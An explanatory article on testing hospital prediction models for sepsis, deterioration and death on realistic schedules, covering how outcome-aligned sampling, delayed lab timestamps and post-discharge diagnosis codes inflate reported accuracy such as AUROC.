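# Testing clinical prediction models on the schedule clinicians can follow

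## From a patient's record to a clinician's action

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a patient is to have a condition, or to develop one within a stated time. Hospitals use such models to look for patients who may soon develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), need intensive care, or return within a month of going home. The estimate helps only when a nurse, doctor or pharmacist receives it and does something for the patient that they would otherwise have done later or not at all.

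Researchers usually first test a model on old patient records, comparing the scores it would have produced with what happened to the patients next. This is cheap, harms nobody, and can cover hundreds of thousands of hospital stays. It also lets researchers choose when to score each patient and ignore whether anyone was available to respond. To see why this matters, readers need some background on hospital records, measures of accuracy, and staff working hours.

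### The record and the score

An electronic health record is a hospital's running file on a patient, stored as a long list of dated entries. *X-FEMR* (2026), a paper on explaining the output of models trained on such records, treats each entry as a code for the test, drug or diagnosis, a numeric value, a text field and a timestamp. A pulse of 112 at 22:40 is one entry. Much of what a doctor would call the patient's story is missing from these entries. *Inferring High-Level Events from Timestamped Data* (2026) gives the example of antibiotics. The record lists single doses, and a reader has to infer from several of them that the patient was on a course of treatment between two dates.

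Many entries have two times, the time when something happened and the availability time, when a live system could first read the entry. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for converting hospital records into research data, stores the two separately and uses an entry in a prediction only if both times fall at or before the moment of prediction. In one of its sample histories, staff took blood for a thyroid test about 40 hours after admission, and the result reached the record at about 48 hours, so a prediction at 44 hours could not use the result.

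A model needs a fixed set of numbers, so developers summarize the entries in each record. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, reduced each patient's glucose readings over the previous 12 hours to a minimum, a mean and a maximum, so a patient with six readings and a patient with two would each have three numbers. A traditional model such as logistic regression then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It converts the total, z, into a risk between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of −3 gives a risk of about 0.05, and a total of −1 gives about 0.27. Developers find the weights by fitting the formula to past patients whose outcomes they know. Newer methods replace the weighted sum with a more complex calculation, but they still produce one number for one patient at one moment.

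That moment is the prediction time. The prediction horizon is the period after it in which the event must occur to count. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, list some of the questions a developer could ask about the same event: will it happen within the next 12 hours, in exactly 12 hours, in 8 to 12 hours, or at any point during this admission? For the same patient, the answer can be yes to the last question and no to the others. The developer also has to decide when and how often staff need an answer, a decision Lauritsen and colleagues thought the published literature had largely neglected.

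### Counting right and wrong alerts

Most hospitals can't act on a bare number, so they pick a threshold, a score above which the system flags the patient. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients at 7 a.m. with a threshold of 0.10, and 20 of the 1,000 deteriorate seriously within 24 hours. That is 2%, close to the daily rate for general wards that Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, work with. The counts might come out like this:

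| | Deteriorated within 24 hours | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 (true positives) | 56 (false positives) | 70 |
| Not flagged | 6 (false negatives) | 924 (true negatives) | 930 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients the model flagged, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of other patients it did not flag, here 924 of 980, or about 94%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the event, here 14 of 70, or 20%. A clinician who answers every alert therefore checks five patients to find one who is about to deteriorate, and a hospital with 100 patients should expect seven alerts a day.

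PPV depends heavily on how common the event is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 500 of the 1,000 patients deteriorate and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model flags 350 of them along with about 29 patients who do not deteriorate. PPV rises from 20% to 92% because more of the patients deteriorate, even though the model is no better than before. A researcher can create a similar difference just by choosing which patients and which hours go into the test.

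The threshold also implies how many false positives are acceptable for each true positive. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that acting at a risk of 10% means accepting up to nine, and acting at 5% means accepting up to nineteen. They want the threshold to be chosen on medical grounds, by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of an unnecessary intervention.

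The most common measure of accuracy, AUROC, doesn't use a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the C-statistic) is the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. In the example, there are 20 × 980 = 19,600 ways to pair a patient who deteriorated with one who didn't. If the patient who deteriorated has the higher score in 16,660 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though no patient would then reach a 10% threshold.

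Experts disagree about how much weight AUROC deserves. Romero-Brufau and colleagues call it misleading when events are rare, and compare two made-up scores to show why. One has an AUROC of 0.93 and a PPV of about 11% at its chosen threshold. The other has a lower AUROC, 0.88, and a PPV of 30%, but catches somewhat fewer cases. Van Calster and colleagues reply to such criticism that AUROC properly measures ranking and misleads only people who want it to measure something else. But they also hold that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. The two groups largely agree on the practical point, since a hospital can't work out from an AUROC how many alerts its staff will have to answer.

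### The hours a ward keeps

Hospitals repeat many laboratory tests every 24 hours, and they often draw the blood early in the morning so that results are ready when the doctors come in. In *Early Morning Blood Draw Timing and Frequency Among Hospitalized Patients*, Colacci, Loffler and colleagues (2026) counted about 3.6 million draws on general medicine units in 18 Ontario hospitals and found that 30.3% took place between 4 and 7 a.m. The share ranged from 6.9% at one hospital to 69.4% at another. If a hospital draws nearly everyone's blood at 5 a.m., a score computed at 3 a.m. uses laboratory values that are almost a day old.

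Next, on rounds, a team of doctors goes from patient to patient, reviewing each patient's condition and any new test results (Al Halabi, Habas and colleagues, 2023, *Time Spent on Medical Round Activities, Distance Walked, and Time-Motion*). In interviews for *Clinician Perspectives on Unmet Needs for Mobile Technology Among Hospitalists*, hospitalists (doctors who look after inpatients full time) reported seeing 10 to 18 patients on rounds. In the eight London stroke units observed for *Temporal structures that determine consistency and quality of care* (Black, Ramsay and colleagues, 2023), the morning round took one to two hours and generated tasks that filled the afternoon. A risk score that appears just before rounds therefore reaches clinicians when they are about to make decisions, but by 2 p.m. they are busy carrying those decisions out.

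Staff change shifts several times a day, at hours that differ by profession. At one of the London units, nurses worked from 07:30 to 20:00 and from 19:30 to 08:00, doctors changed at 09:00, 17:00 and 21:00, and therapists worked from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays only. Across the units, consultants (senior doctors) came in at weekends but were available only by telephone at night. Each change brings a handoff, in which the departing clinician tells the arriving one how each patient is doing and what remains to be done, such as following up a pending test. *By the Light of Day* (Devendra, Ortiz and Haber, 2019) describes an American hospital where the night residents worked from 8 p.m. to 9 a.m. and spent the last hour presenting the night's new admissions to the day teams.

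Clinicians often provide cross-coverage on nights and weekends, temporarily caring for patients who are not usually theirs. Sun and Maniatis (2014), in *Scheduling in the context of resident duty hour reform*, note that covering doctors take on other services' patients as well as their own, know those patients less well, and often deal only with emergencies. The patient-to-provider ratio, the number of patients one clinician is responsible for at a given time, also changes with the time of day. *Patient severity matters for night-shift workload for internal medicine residents in Taiwan* describes a ward where the day doctor had 36 beds in the morning. A second doctor took 18 of them from 1 p.m. and had all 36 after the day doctor left at 5 p.m.

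Some predictions go to people outside the ward team. One project described in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notifies pharmacists of inpatients at high risk of vomiting. Other predictions go to a consult team, a specialist or small group who visits selected patients across the hospital and may work only on certain days. In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021) consider a provider who sees up to eight surgical patients a day and in one version works only on Mondays. Capacity is the number of patients a clinician or team can assess in a shift or clinic day, which is eight for this provider.

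The prediction schedule is the set of times at which a hospital runs a model and the output reaches someone who can act on it. If a model runs every hour but a pharmacist only reads its results in a daily 9 a.m. email, the prediction schedule is once a day.

### One patient, from Tuesday to Wednesday

Mr. Hale, an invented patient, is recovering from bowel surgery on a general ward. Every hour, the hospital's model estimates his risk of going to intensive care within 12 hours, and it sends an alert to the ward doctor's phone if the estimate is 0.15 or above.

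At 05:10 on Tuesday a nurse draws his routine blood. The laboratory posts unremarkable results at 06:20, and at 07:00 his score is 0.04. The surgeons reach him on rounds at 09:20, find him comfortable and let him start eating. At 14:00 a nurse charts a slight fever and a pulse of 96, and his score rises to 0.07. The day doctor hands over at 17:00 with nothing particular to report about him. At 21:00 the night doctor takes over, covering 70 patients on three wards and having met none of them before.

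At 22:40 a nurse charts a pulse of 112, fast breathing and falling blood pressure. The 23:00 score is 0.19 and the alert goes out. The night doctor is two floors up with a sicker patient and reaches Mr. Hale at 00:50. The doctor suspects that the bowel is leaking where the surgeons joined it, and at 00:58 orders blood cultures, antibiotics, a scan and a lactate test, which helps to show how sick he is. The orders enter the record like any other entry, and the 01:00 score rises to 0.44. A high lactate result appears at 01:55, and the 02:00 score is 0.61. Mr. Hale goes to intensive care at 04:30.

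The model scored the patient above the alert threshold every hour from 23:00 to 04:00, and all six alerts were correct. Only the first two came before the doctor had ordered anything.

### When a correct prediction is of use

A correct prediction can change what happens to a patient only if the data behind it already exists, the clinician has not yet acted, someone who can respond is on duty, and that person has time for this patient. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other three are met.

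The nurse also draws routine blood at 05:10 from the woman across from Mr. Hale, but a slow analyser delays her result until 07:25. It shows that her kidneys are failing, and that afternoon she goes to intensive care. A researcher who files results under the time of the draw computes a score of 0.40 for 06:00. But at 06:00 the live system had only the previous day's kidney results and would have produced a score of about 0.05.

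Mr. Hale's 02:00 score arrives after the clinician has acted. Every entry behind it was on file by then, so it breaks no rule about timing. But Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that an order for a test can reflect a clinician's suspicion, and that information may not exist before the clinician becomes suspicious. A late score is of very little use as a warning to the doctor who ordered the tests, though it may still serve some other purpose, such as deciding how closely to watch a patient whose work-up is under way.

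The other two failures don't involve the model's inputs. Suppose a second model predicts return to hospital within 30 days, and a consult team works on Mondays and Wednesdays to prevent such returns. The model flags a patient on Thursday morning, but nobody on the team sees the alert before the patient goes home on Friday. The patient returns ten days later with an infected wound. The following Monday, the model has flagged 20 patients, but the team can see only eight. The patient ranked thirteenth goes home that evening without being seen and also returns to hospital.

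In an ordinary test on past records, all four of these predictions count as true positives. Each raises the model's sensitivity and PPV as much as an alert that saved someone's life.

This is why an accuracy figure means little without the schedule on which the model was run. Suppose one researcher tests the model that scored Mr. Hale as if the hospital ran it once a day, at 07:00. Mr. Hale's only score on Tuesday is 0.04, and its 12-hour horizon ends at 19:00, so the result counts as a true negative. He has left the ward by the next morning, so this test never counts him as a case. A second researcher tests the model hourly and gets 12 scores within the 12 hours before the transfer, from 17:00 to 04:00, six of them above the threshold. A third counts back two and a half hours from the transfer and finds the score of 0.61, but nobody on the ward could have known to choose that time.

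## Choosing the moment of prediction

The researcher who counted back two and a half hours from Mr. Hale's transfer used an outcome-dependent reference point, while the one who scored him at 07:00 used an outcome-independent one, a time that could have been set a week earlier. Both were looking up the output of a finished model. Developers face the same choice earlier, when they decide which moments in past hospital stays to train a model on and which to test it on.

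### Cutting a stay into examples

A model learns from examples, each pairing the data available at one prediction time with the correct answer. To make an example, Sherman and colleagues set the prediction time relative to a reference point, then check whether the event occurred within the horizon. A stay can provide a single example, perhaps 12 hours after admission, or repeated examples until the patient leaves.

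Suppose Mr. Hale came into hospital at 07:00 on Sunday and the horizon is 12 hours. Predictions every 12 hours from admission give five examples before his transfer at 04:30 on Wednesday. The answer is "no" for the first four and "yes" for the last, at 19:00 on Tuesday. Counting back 12 hours from the transfer gives one example, at 16:30 on Tuesday, with the answer "yes". Lauritsen and colleagues call examples left-aligned if they line up at a moment such as admission, and right-aligned if they line up at the event or, for patients who never had one, at the end of the stay.

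Much of the difficulty comes from patients who never deteriorate. They have no event to count back from, so the developer has to choose a time, and the obvious choice is discharge.

### Patients about to go home look well

If a model is tested 24 hours before the end of every stay, the test compares patients a day from death with patients a day from going home. Hospitals generally keep patients until they are stable, so those going home have settled vital signs and improving blood tests. Almost any model can tell the two groups apart. The doctor on the ward has the harder job of picking out the few patients who will get worse from a larger number who also look ill but will recover. Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) rejected the comparison with patients near discharge for their sepsis model because it "would be too easy" (*An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time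 Validation*).

Sherman and colleagues measured how much the choice of prediction time matters. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of 58,976 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital, and a simple linear model with 1,222 inputs that mostly summarized the previous 12 hours. They split the admissions at random 100 times, training on three quarters and testing on the rest each time, and averaged the results.

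One task was to predict death during the stay, using 49,909 adult admissions, 5,244 of which ended in death. The team made one prediction per patient, either 12 hours after admission or 24 hours before death or discharge. They also built versions that predicted repeatedly through the stay. The other task was to predict hypokalemia (a potassium level below 3.5) within 12 hours, which might spare some patients an extra blood test. The model ran either every 12 hours from admission or 12 hours before each potassium test.

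| Task | Training examples | Test examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, one prediction per stay | Counted back from death or discharge | Counted back | 0.963 |
| Death, repeated predictions | Counted back from death or discharge | Counted from admission | 0.831 |
| Death, repeated predictions | Counted from admission | Counted from admission | 0.882 |
| Low potassium | Counted back from the test | Counted back | 0.897 |
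| Low potassium | Counted back from the test | Counted from admission | 0.740 |
| Low potassium | Counted from admission | Counted from admission | 0.829 |

A reader who saw only 0.963 would think the mortality problem nearly solved. The difference between 0.963 and 0.831 doesn't show how much realistic testing lowers performance, because the two figures come from different set-ups, one with a single prediction per stay and one with many. The potassium figures allow a more direct comparison. The same training method gives 0.897 on a test that counts back and 0.740 on one that counts forward from admission.

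Another result may help explain the 0.963. When Sherman and colleagues created examples at 24-hour steps back to admission, instead of only for the last day, the model did relatively poorly even on test examples made the same way. They suspected that the single-prediction test had contained only the easiest cases, those just before the end of the stay.

The table also shows that the choice affects training. On the realistic test sets, models trained on examples counted from admission beat models trained on examples counted back from the event, by 0.882 to 0.831 for death and by 0.829 to 0.740 for potassium. The potassium scores need some caution because, when a patient had no measurement at the target time, the team used the latest earlier one as the answer. If a patient was tested at 06:00 and not again that day, the right answer for midnight would be the 06:00 value, which a model running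 at noon already had as an input. This rule may account for some of the 0.829 and some of its lead. The mortality comparison doesn't have this problem because death is always recorded.

### When and how often to predict

After choosing a reference point that doesn't depend on the outcome, the developer must still decide when and how often to predict. Widely used intensive care scores such as APACHE and SAPS work from one fixed time early in the stay. Sherman and colleagues trained one mortality model on a single example per patient, taken 12 hours after admission, and another on examples from throughout the stay, then tested both repeatedly during the stay. The single-example model reached 0.821 and the other 0.882, so developers shouldn't simply keep using a model trained on first-day examples later in the stay.

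Rolling examples create a different imbalance. A 60-day stay yields about 60 daily examples and a three-day stay about three, so a few very long stays can dominate the training. Sherman and colleagues drew six examples at random from each patient (the median stay was roughly six days), and the AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.900.

They also tried a model that runs only when staff order a potassium test and estimates the result. It reached only 0.738, even though it did not have to predict a future value. Clinicians who order a test often suspect that the value has changed, so the model is not run on many of the easy cases, in which nothing has changed. The team warned against comparing 0.738 directly with 0.829, since the two models predict different things at different sets of moments. They added that clinicians with such a tool might start to consult it more often, which would change the mix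 of cases again.

Lauritsen and colleagues later ran a similar comparison for sepsis, using 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital. They trained five types of model on each of four sets of examples. The best AUROC was 0.906 in the event-based design, which fixed sepsis cases at 12 hours before onset and other patients at a random time. It was 0.756 with predictions every six hours, and 0.747 and 0.779 in two more realistic designs. The event-based model also associated high blood oxygen with sepsis, which is medically backwards.

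The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of model. Extremely randomized trees, a method that combines many decision trees, fell from 0.906 to 0.566 on six-hourly predictions, which is close to guessing. XGBoost, another tree-based method, fell only from 0.777 to 0.756. A developer who used the event-based test to choose between them would have picked extremely randomized trees, which did much worse on the more realistic schedule.

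The sampling also changed how rare sepsis appeared to be. The event-based set had one positive example for every 15 negative ones, while the six-hourly set had one for every 750. A model with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94% would have a PPV of about 44% in the event-based set and 1.5% in the six-hourly set.

### Inventing an onset for patients who never had one

Developers who want to keep counting back from the event can at least avoid discharge as the comparison. They give each comparison patient, or control, an artificial onset somewhere in the middle of the stay. Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, sorted the methods into three types. Suppose a patient develops sepsis 30 hours into a 120-hour stay, and the control stays for 200 hours:

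- Absolute matching uses the same number of hours since admission, so the control's artificial onset is at hour 30.
- Relative matching uses the same fraction of the stay, here a quarter, which puts it at hour 50.
- Random matching picks any hour, often with a rule that keeps it away from discharge.

Futoma and colleagues used relative matching, with four controls of similar length of stay for each sepsis patient. Moor and colleagues report that performance dropped drastically compared with an earlier version of the work, which had used discharge as the control time.

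Matching cases to controls has to account for the length of the record as well as how ill the patient appears. In the data behind *MGP-AttTCN* (2021), a sepsis model for intensive care, the median patient who developed sepsis did so 3.4 hours after admission, while the others stayed longer and mostly recovered. If the sepsis records stop at onset and the rest run to discharge, a rule that labels every short record "sepsis" would perform very well without using any clinical measurements. *MGP-AttTCN* therefore cuts each control's record to the length of a sepsis patient's.

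Removing length of stay from the inputs isn't enough, because other inputs carry the same information. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) gives the example of weaning from a ventilator, which usually happens near the end of a stay. If only the controls' records extend that far, a record of weaning shows that the patient never developed sepsis. Sherman and colleagues cite a published sepsis tool that includes length of stay itself among its inputs, although nobody knows that number until the patient has left.

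Random matching can leave part of this clue in place. If sepsis tends to begin in the first hours and the controls' artificial onsets are spread evenly across their stays, the controls will on average have been in hospital longer than the sepsis patients when the two are compared. Relative matching has a related weakness because it gives controls with long stays late onsets, which is presumably why Futoma and colleagues also matched on length of stay. Absolute matching handles time since admission best. But all three methods still base the sepsis patients' prediction time on the onset, which staff can't know in advance.

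*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) measured how a form of absolute matching affected already trained models. The models scored each patient once, six hours before the real or artificial onset. On MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, matching lowered the AUROC by 0.14 compared with using the end of the control's record. On data from intensive care units in Berlin, it made very little difference.

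Differences in length of stay may help explain this. In MIMIC-IV, sepsis patients had a shorter median stay than controls (0.8 days against 1.7), but in Berlin they had a longer one (2.0 days against 1.0). A model that had learned to associate short records with sepsis in MIMIC-IV would have gained nothing from it in Berlin. Do and colleagues, however, attribute the inflated scores mainly to controls being stable in the hours before discharge. Either way, nobody can correct a published AUROC for unmatched controls by subtracting a standard amount.

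### How common the practice still is

Of the 22 intensive care sepsis studies that Moor and colleagues reviewed, 19 trained their models on data up to sepsis onset and tested them at set times before it. Sixteen of the 22 didn't detail how they chose the comparison times, so readers can't tell how easy their tests were.

The evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from individual papers rather than a count, but the practice has clearly continued. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction* (2025), on a sepsis score for all departments of a French hospital, took its windows at onset for sepsis patients and at random times for everyone else. The paper acknowledges that this favours the model. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* (2026) calls its design right-aligned, with sliding windows. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level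 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) includes a test that uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for sepsis patients and the highest score from the whole stay for the others.

Reviewers also still group results by how long before the event the prediction was made. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) pooled eight studies that predicted sepsis up to four hours ahead and 22 that predicted it earlier. The average AUROC was 0.894 for the short lead times and 0.926 for the long ones, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. The higher average for long lead times is surprising, because Do and colleagues found that a given model generally did better closer to onset. Differences in how the studies defined their windows could explain it. The grouping doesn't show how each study chose its test examples, so it can't be used to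 count how many studies used event-based testing.

Some papers give no prediction time. In *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies of the database and found a 2024 mortality model with no defined starting time or prediction window. They advise researchers to define the clinical decision and the starting time before working with the data.

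Other recent work does use prediction times that a hospital could know. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* (2026) includes a model that repeatedly uses the last 24 hours of data to predict septic shock in the next 24. *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU* (2026) predicts from the first 24 hours in intensive care and includes only patients who survived that long. A hospital could apply that rule because it knows at hour 24 who is still there, but the result doesn't apply to patients who deteriorate on the first day.

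Lauritsen and colleagues left out every stay shorter than 24 hours or longer than 50 days. They note that staff couldn't do this in real time, because they don't know on the first morning how long a patient will stay. Setting prediction times independently of the outcome doesn't help much if researchers use later information to decide which patients to include.

### What counting back is good for

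Event-based sampling comes from the case-control study, in which researchers compare people who have a disease with people who don't. It is cheap, makes full use of rare cases, and lets researchers start without waiting years for events to happen. Sherman and colleagues accept that such samples can help explain how a disease develops. Do and colleagues think scoring models at a fixed time before onset is useful for comparing how early they can detect a signal.

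*Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) uses the discovery of Lyme disease to show the value and the limit of looking back from known cases. The disease usually starts with a tick bite, followed by a ring-shaped rash and then painful joints. In the 1970s, researchers worked backward from patients with joint symptoms and correctly identified the rash as a warning sign, but they missed the bite. A doctor who relied on their work would have had no reason to worry about a patient who had only been bitten.

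The same gap can occur in a model's training data. Yuan and colleagues trained models to predict childbirth from insurance records, using 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December 2015 and 30,000 who did not give birth that year. One set of models was trained on a single month of records from three months before each birth, when all the mothers were well into pregnancy. These models did very well on test data selected the same way, but much worse when they had to predict births that year from everyone's January records. Most of the women who gave birth between October and December had only just conceived by January or had not yet conceived, and the models confidently predicted that they would not give birth. Models trained on January records from the start performed somewhere in between and were appropriately uncertain about the late births. The more complex neural network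 did better than logistic regression on the artificial test but worse on the realistic January test.

Childbirth is an extreme case, as Yuan and colleagues say, because the records change abruptly at conception. Looking back does less harm when the course of the illness fits inside the window. They give the example of Henry Whitehead, who investigated the 1854 cholera outbreak in London by asking what water victims drank in the days before they died. Cholera develops within five days, so the relevant drink usually fell inside the period he asked about. If the disease had been typhoid, which can take 30 days to develop, the drink would often have fallen outside that period.

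Developers can justify training on event-based examples if the examples cover the whole period leading up to the event. Yuan and colleagues suggest varying the look-back time at random over a long enough period, or taking several windows from each patient. A realistic test can show whether this works for a given model.

The defence doesn't apply to testing. Futoma and colleagues trained their sepsis model on matched, event-based examples, and their first evaluation also lined patients up by onset. Nobody in a hospital would know the time of onset in advance, so they added a second test, in which the model scored each patient every hour using only the data up to that hour. *Deep Learning Model to Predict Serious Infection Among Children* (2021) describes a model that also runs at regular intervals, every eight hours, which the developers chose to match shift changes and rounds. It starts when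 a child is admitted or first has a central line (a tube into a large vein), and it predicts infection over the next 48 hours.

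## Data that did not yet exist at the bedside

An hourly test that uses only the data up to each hour, like the second one Futoma and colleagues ran, excludes information clinicians did not yet have only if the time stored with each entry is when that entry became available. In many research databases the stored time is earlier, by minutes for some entries and by days for others.

### One blood test, four times

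The woman across from Mr. Hale, whose kidneys were failing, had a blood test on Tuesday morning. Four different times belong to it:

- At about 02:00 her kidney function began to fall. No entry marks this moment.
- At 05:10 the nurse drew her blood. The result describes her kidneys as they were then.
- At 07:25 the laboratory entered the result.
- At 07:30 the model could first read it, because the computer that runs the model collects new results every ten minutes.

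If a researcher files the result under 05:10, an hourly model can use it at 06:00 in the researcher's test but only at 08:00 in the live system. If the hospital runs the model only at 07:00, just before rounds, the gap grows from two hours to a full day. The researcher's version flags the patient on Tuesday morning. The live version would first have used the result on Wednesday morning, after she had gone to intensive care on Tuesday afternoon.

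Researchers can avoid this if the database recorded when each result became available. MIMIC-III, which Sherman and colleagues used, has only one time for each laboratory result. According to MIMIC's documentation, this is when staff took the sample, and results come back within 4 to 12 hours. The table therefore doesn't show when a doctor could have read a particular result. The newer MIMIC-IV has both times. According to MIMIC's *labevents* page, "charttime" is usually when staff took the specimen, and "storetime" is when care providers could have had the result.

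Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, advise developers to use the recording time for a model's inputs. They recommend the collection time for determining when an outcome such as kidney injury began, because the result describes the patient at that time.

### From minutes to hours

Delays vary a good deal between tests. *MILM* (2026), which describes a language model trained on intensive care records, lists the median gap between the two MIMIC-IV times. It was about 3 minutes for glucose, 32 minutes for a white cell count, 65 minutes for creatinine (a measure of kidney function), 95 minutes for the level of the antibiotic vancomycin, and more than three hours for radiology reports.

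*MILM* also measured how the delays affected a model that predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours in intensive care. At the 24-hour mark, 3.3% of laboratory values and 13.5% of notes were still pending, mostly from the last few hours, when information is often most useful. Dropping the pending entries lowered the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.795. Withholding only the values, so that the model could still use the fact that staff had taken a test, lowered it to 0.803. The loss is modest, but a model that runs a few hours after admission would have a larger share of its data pending.

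Readings that nurses type in by hand can take longer to reach the record than a white cell count. *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System* found an average delay on a general ward of 44.7 minutes between measuring vital signs and recording them, compared with 4.3 minutes with wireless transfer. Without wireless transfer, staff called the rapid response team (an emergency team for deteriorating patients) an average of 41.8 minutes after the measurement. On average, then, the readings reached the record slightly after the call, too late for an alert based on them to prompt it.

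Some live systems are much faster. In *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model*, Jiao and Kannampallil (2024) ran a model every minute during operations at four hospitals to predict how long each would last. The average delay between a clinician's entry and the model's use of it was 3.22 minutes for drugs, 3.26 minutes for events such as intubation and 2.72 minutes for readings such as heart rate. The model's average error was about 27 minutes, so a three-minute delay probably made little difference. However, the delay figures exclude any time that passed before the clinician made the entry.

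### Recorded times that mislead

That earlier gap is hard to measure because staff often enter a time that suits the form. In an example from Albu and colleagues, a nurse completes a task at 09:12 and records it at 11:31, after finishing the round, and the software gives it the planned time of 08:00. A researcher who trusts the 08:00 gives the model the entry about three and a half hours before it was recorded. Albu and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a large share of the times in a column fall exactly on the hour.

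The same practice appears in MIMIC-III and comes from paper charts with one block for each hour. MIMIC's documentation gives the example of a heart rate charted at 04:00 that staff validated at 04:40. Validation can also come before the charted time, as when a nurse validates a coma score at 03:50 and charts it under 04:00.

In interviews for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, nurses described catching up on assessments just before leaving and ticking off a whole morning's patient education at noon. One nurse said staff might give insulin before the doctor had updated the order, "yet the time on your records looks perfect". Filtering data by timestamp cannot correct for these errors because the recorded times are themselves wrong.

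Some databases do not record when an entry was made. In the data for *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which tries to forecast clinicians' daily assessments, all 585,791 form entries have the time 14:00. That time marks the 24-hour interval the form describes, and the team could not find out when anyone had filled it in. Earlier work had used patient data up to six hours before the form's 14:00, a cutoff inside the period being assessed. The new paper adds a stricter test that uses data only up to 14:00 the day before.

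### Revised values and fields from the research database

An entry can also change after staff make it. A laboratory may post a preliminary result, then update and validate it, but most extracts keep only the last version. If that version is stamped with the original time, the model receives the correction before anyone made it. If it is stamped with the time of the last change, the test leaves out a preliminary value that the ward already had. Albu and colleagues say that laboratory values rarely change and that updates usually follow within minutes or hours, so this is probably a smaller problem than late notes or diagnosis codes.

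A single row can also mix early and late information. The entry for a drug infusion may list the start time next to the total amount given, which nobody knows until the infusion stops. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), a paper on language models that search patient records, therefore withholds the amount and duration until the treatment ends.

Other fields exist only because someone assembled the research database after the patient had left. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports an audit of its own mortality model, which found the total length of the intensive care stay among the inputs. Longer stays went with a higher risk of death, but the model was supposed to predict at 48 hours, before the total was known. The paper removes the field and replaces its earlier results. Patient numbers can also reveal the outcome. Lasko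 and colleagues describe a dataset built from one source with mostly positive cases and another with mostly negative ones. If the researchers number the patients source by source, a model can learn that low numbers mean disease.

Jiao and Kannampallil had used the surgeon's identity in earlier models, but their live feed did not include it, so they used the surgical service instead.

### Diagnosis codes from after discharge

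Diagnosis codes have the longest of the common delays. Hospitals bill for a stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard list of conditions, and both versions of MIMIC include these codes. For MIMIC-III, the hospital generates them for billing at the end of the stay, according to MIMIC's *diagnoses icd* page. For MIMIC-IV, according to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* page, trained staff determine them by reading the signed clinical notes, and the hospital bills for them at discharge.

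Many researchers use the codes anyway. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC, starting with those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 studies that predicted something that would happen during the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used that admission's codes as inputs. This is a form of label leakage, in which a model's inputs include information that reveals the outcome and would be missing, or no longer useful, when the model is used in practice.

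To test how well the codes alone predict death in hospital, Ramadan and colleagues trained three models without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. They used 422,534 admissions, of which 2.0% ended in death. The AUROCs were 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest. All three did better than published models that used much more of the record.

The most influential codes explain the result. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for a palliative care encounter by 98. The tree-based models also relied heavily on do-not-resuscitate status and acute respiratory failure. Superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians may document this injury when the patient has nothing more serious to record, which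 would make the code a sign of survival.

Some diagnoses, such as a broken leg, are obvious on arrival, but MIMIC's codes have no times that would let a researcher pick these out. The "present on admission" flag in some databases doesn't solve this problem. Coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes, and it marks conditions the patient had on arrival, whether or not anyone had diagnosed them by then.

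Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the 37 published models without the codes, so their figures don't show how far any of those results were inflated. Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring this with EHR2Trace. They used logistic regression to predict, six hours after admission, whether each of 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients would die by the day after discharge. One version of the records had only the entries available by the six-hour mark. Another moved all of the stay's diagnoses back to the time of admission.

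| Training records | Test records | AUROC at six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Available entries only | Available entries only | 0.829 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Available entries only | 0.642 |

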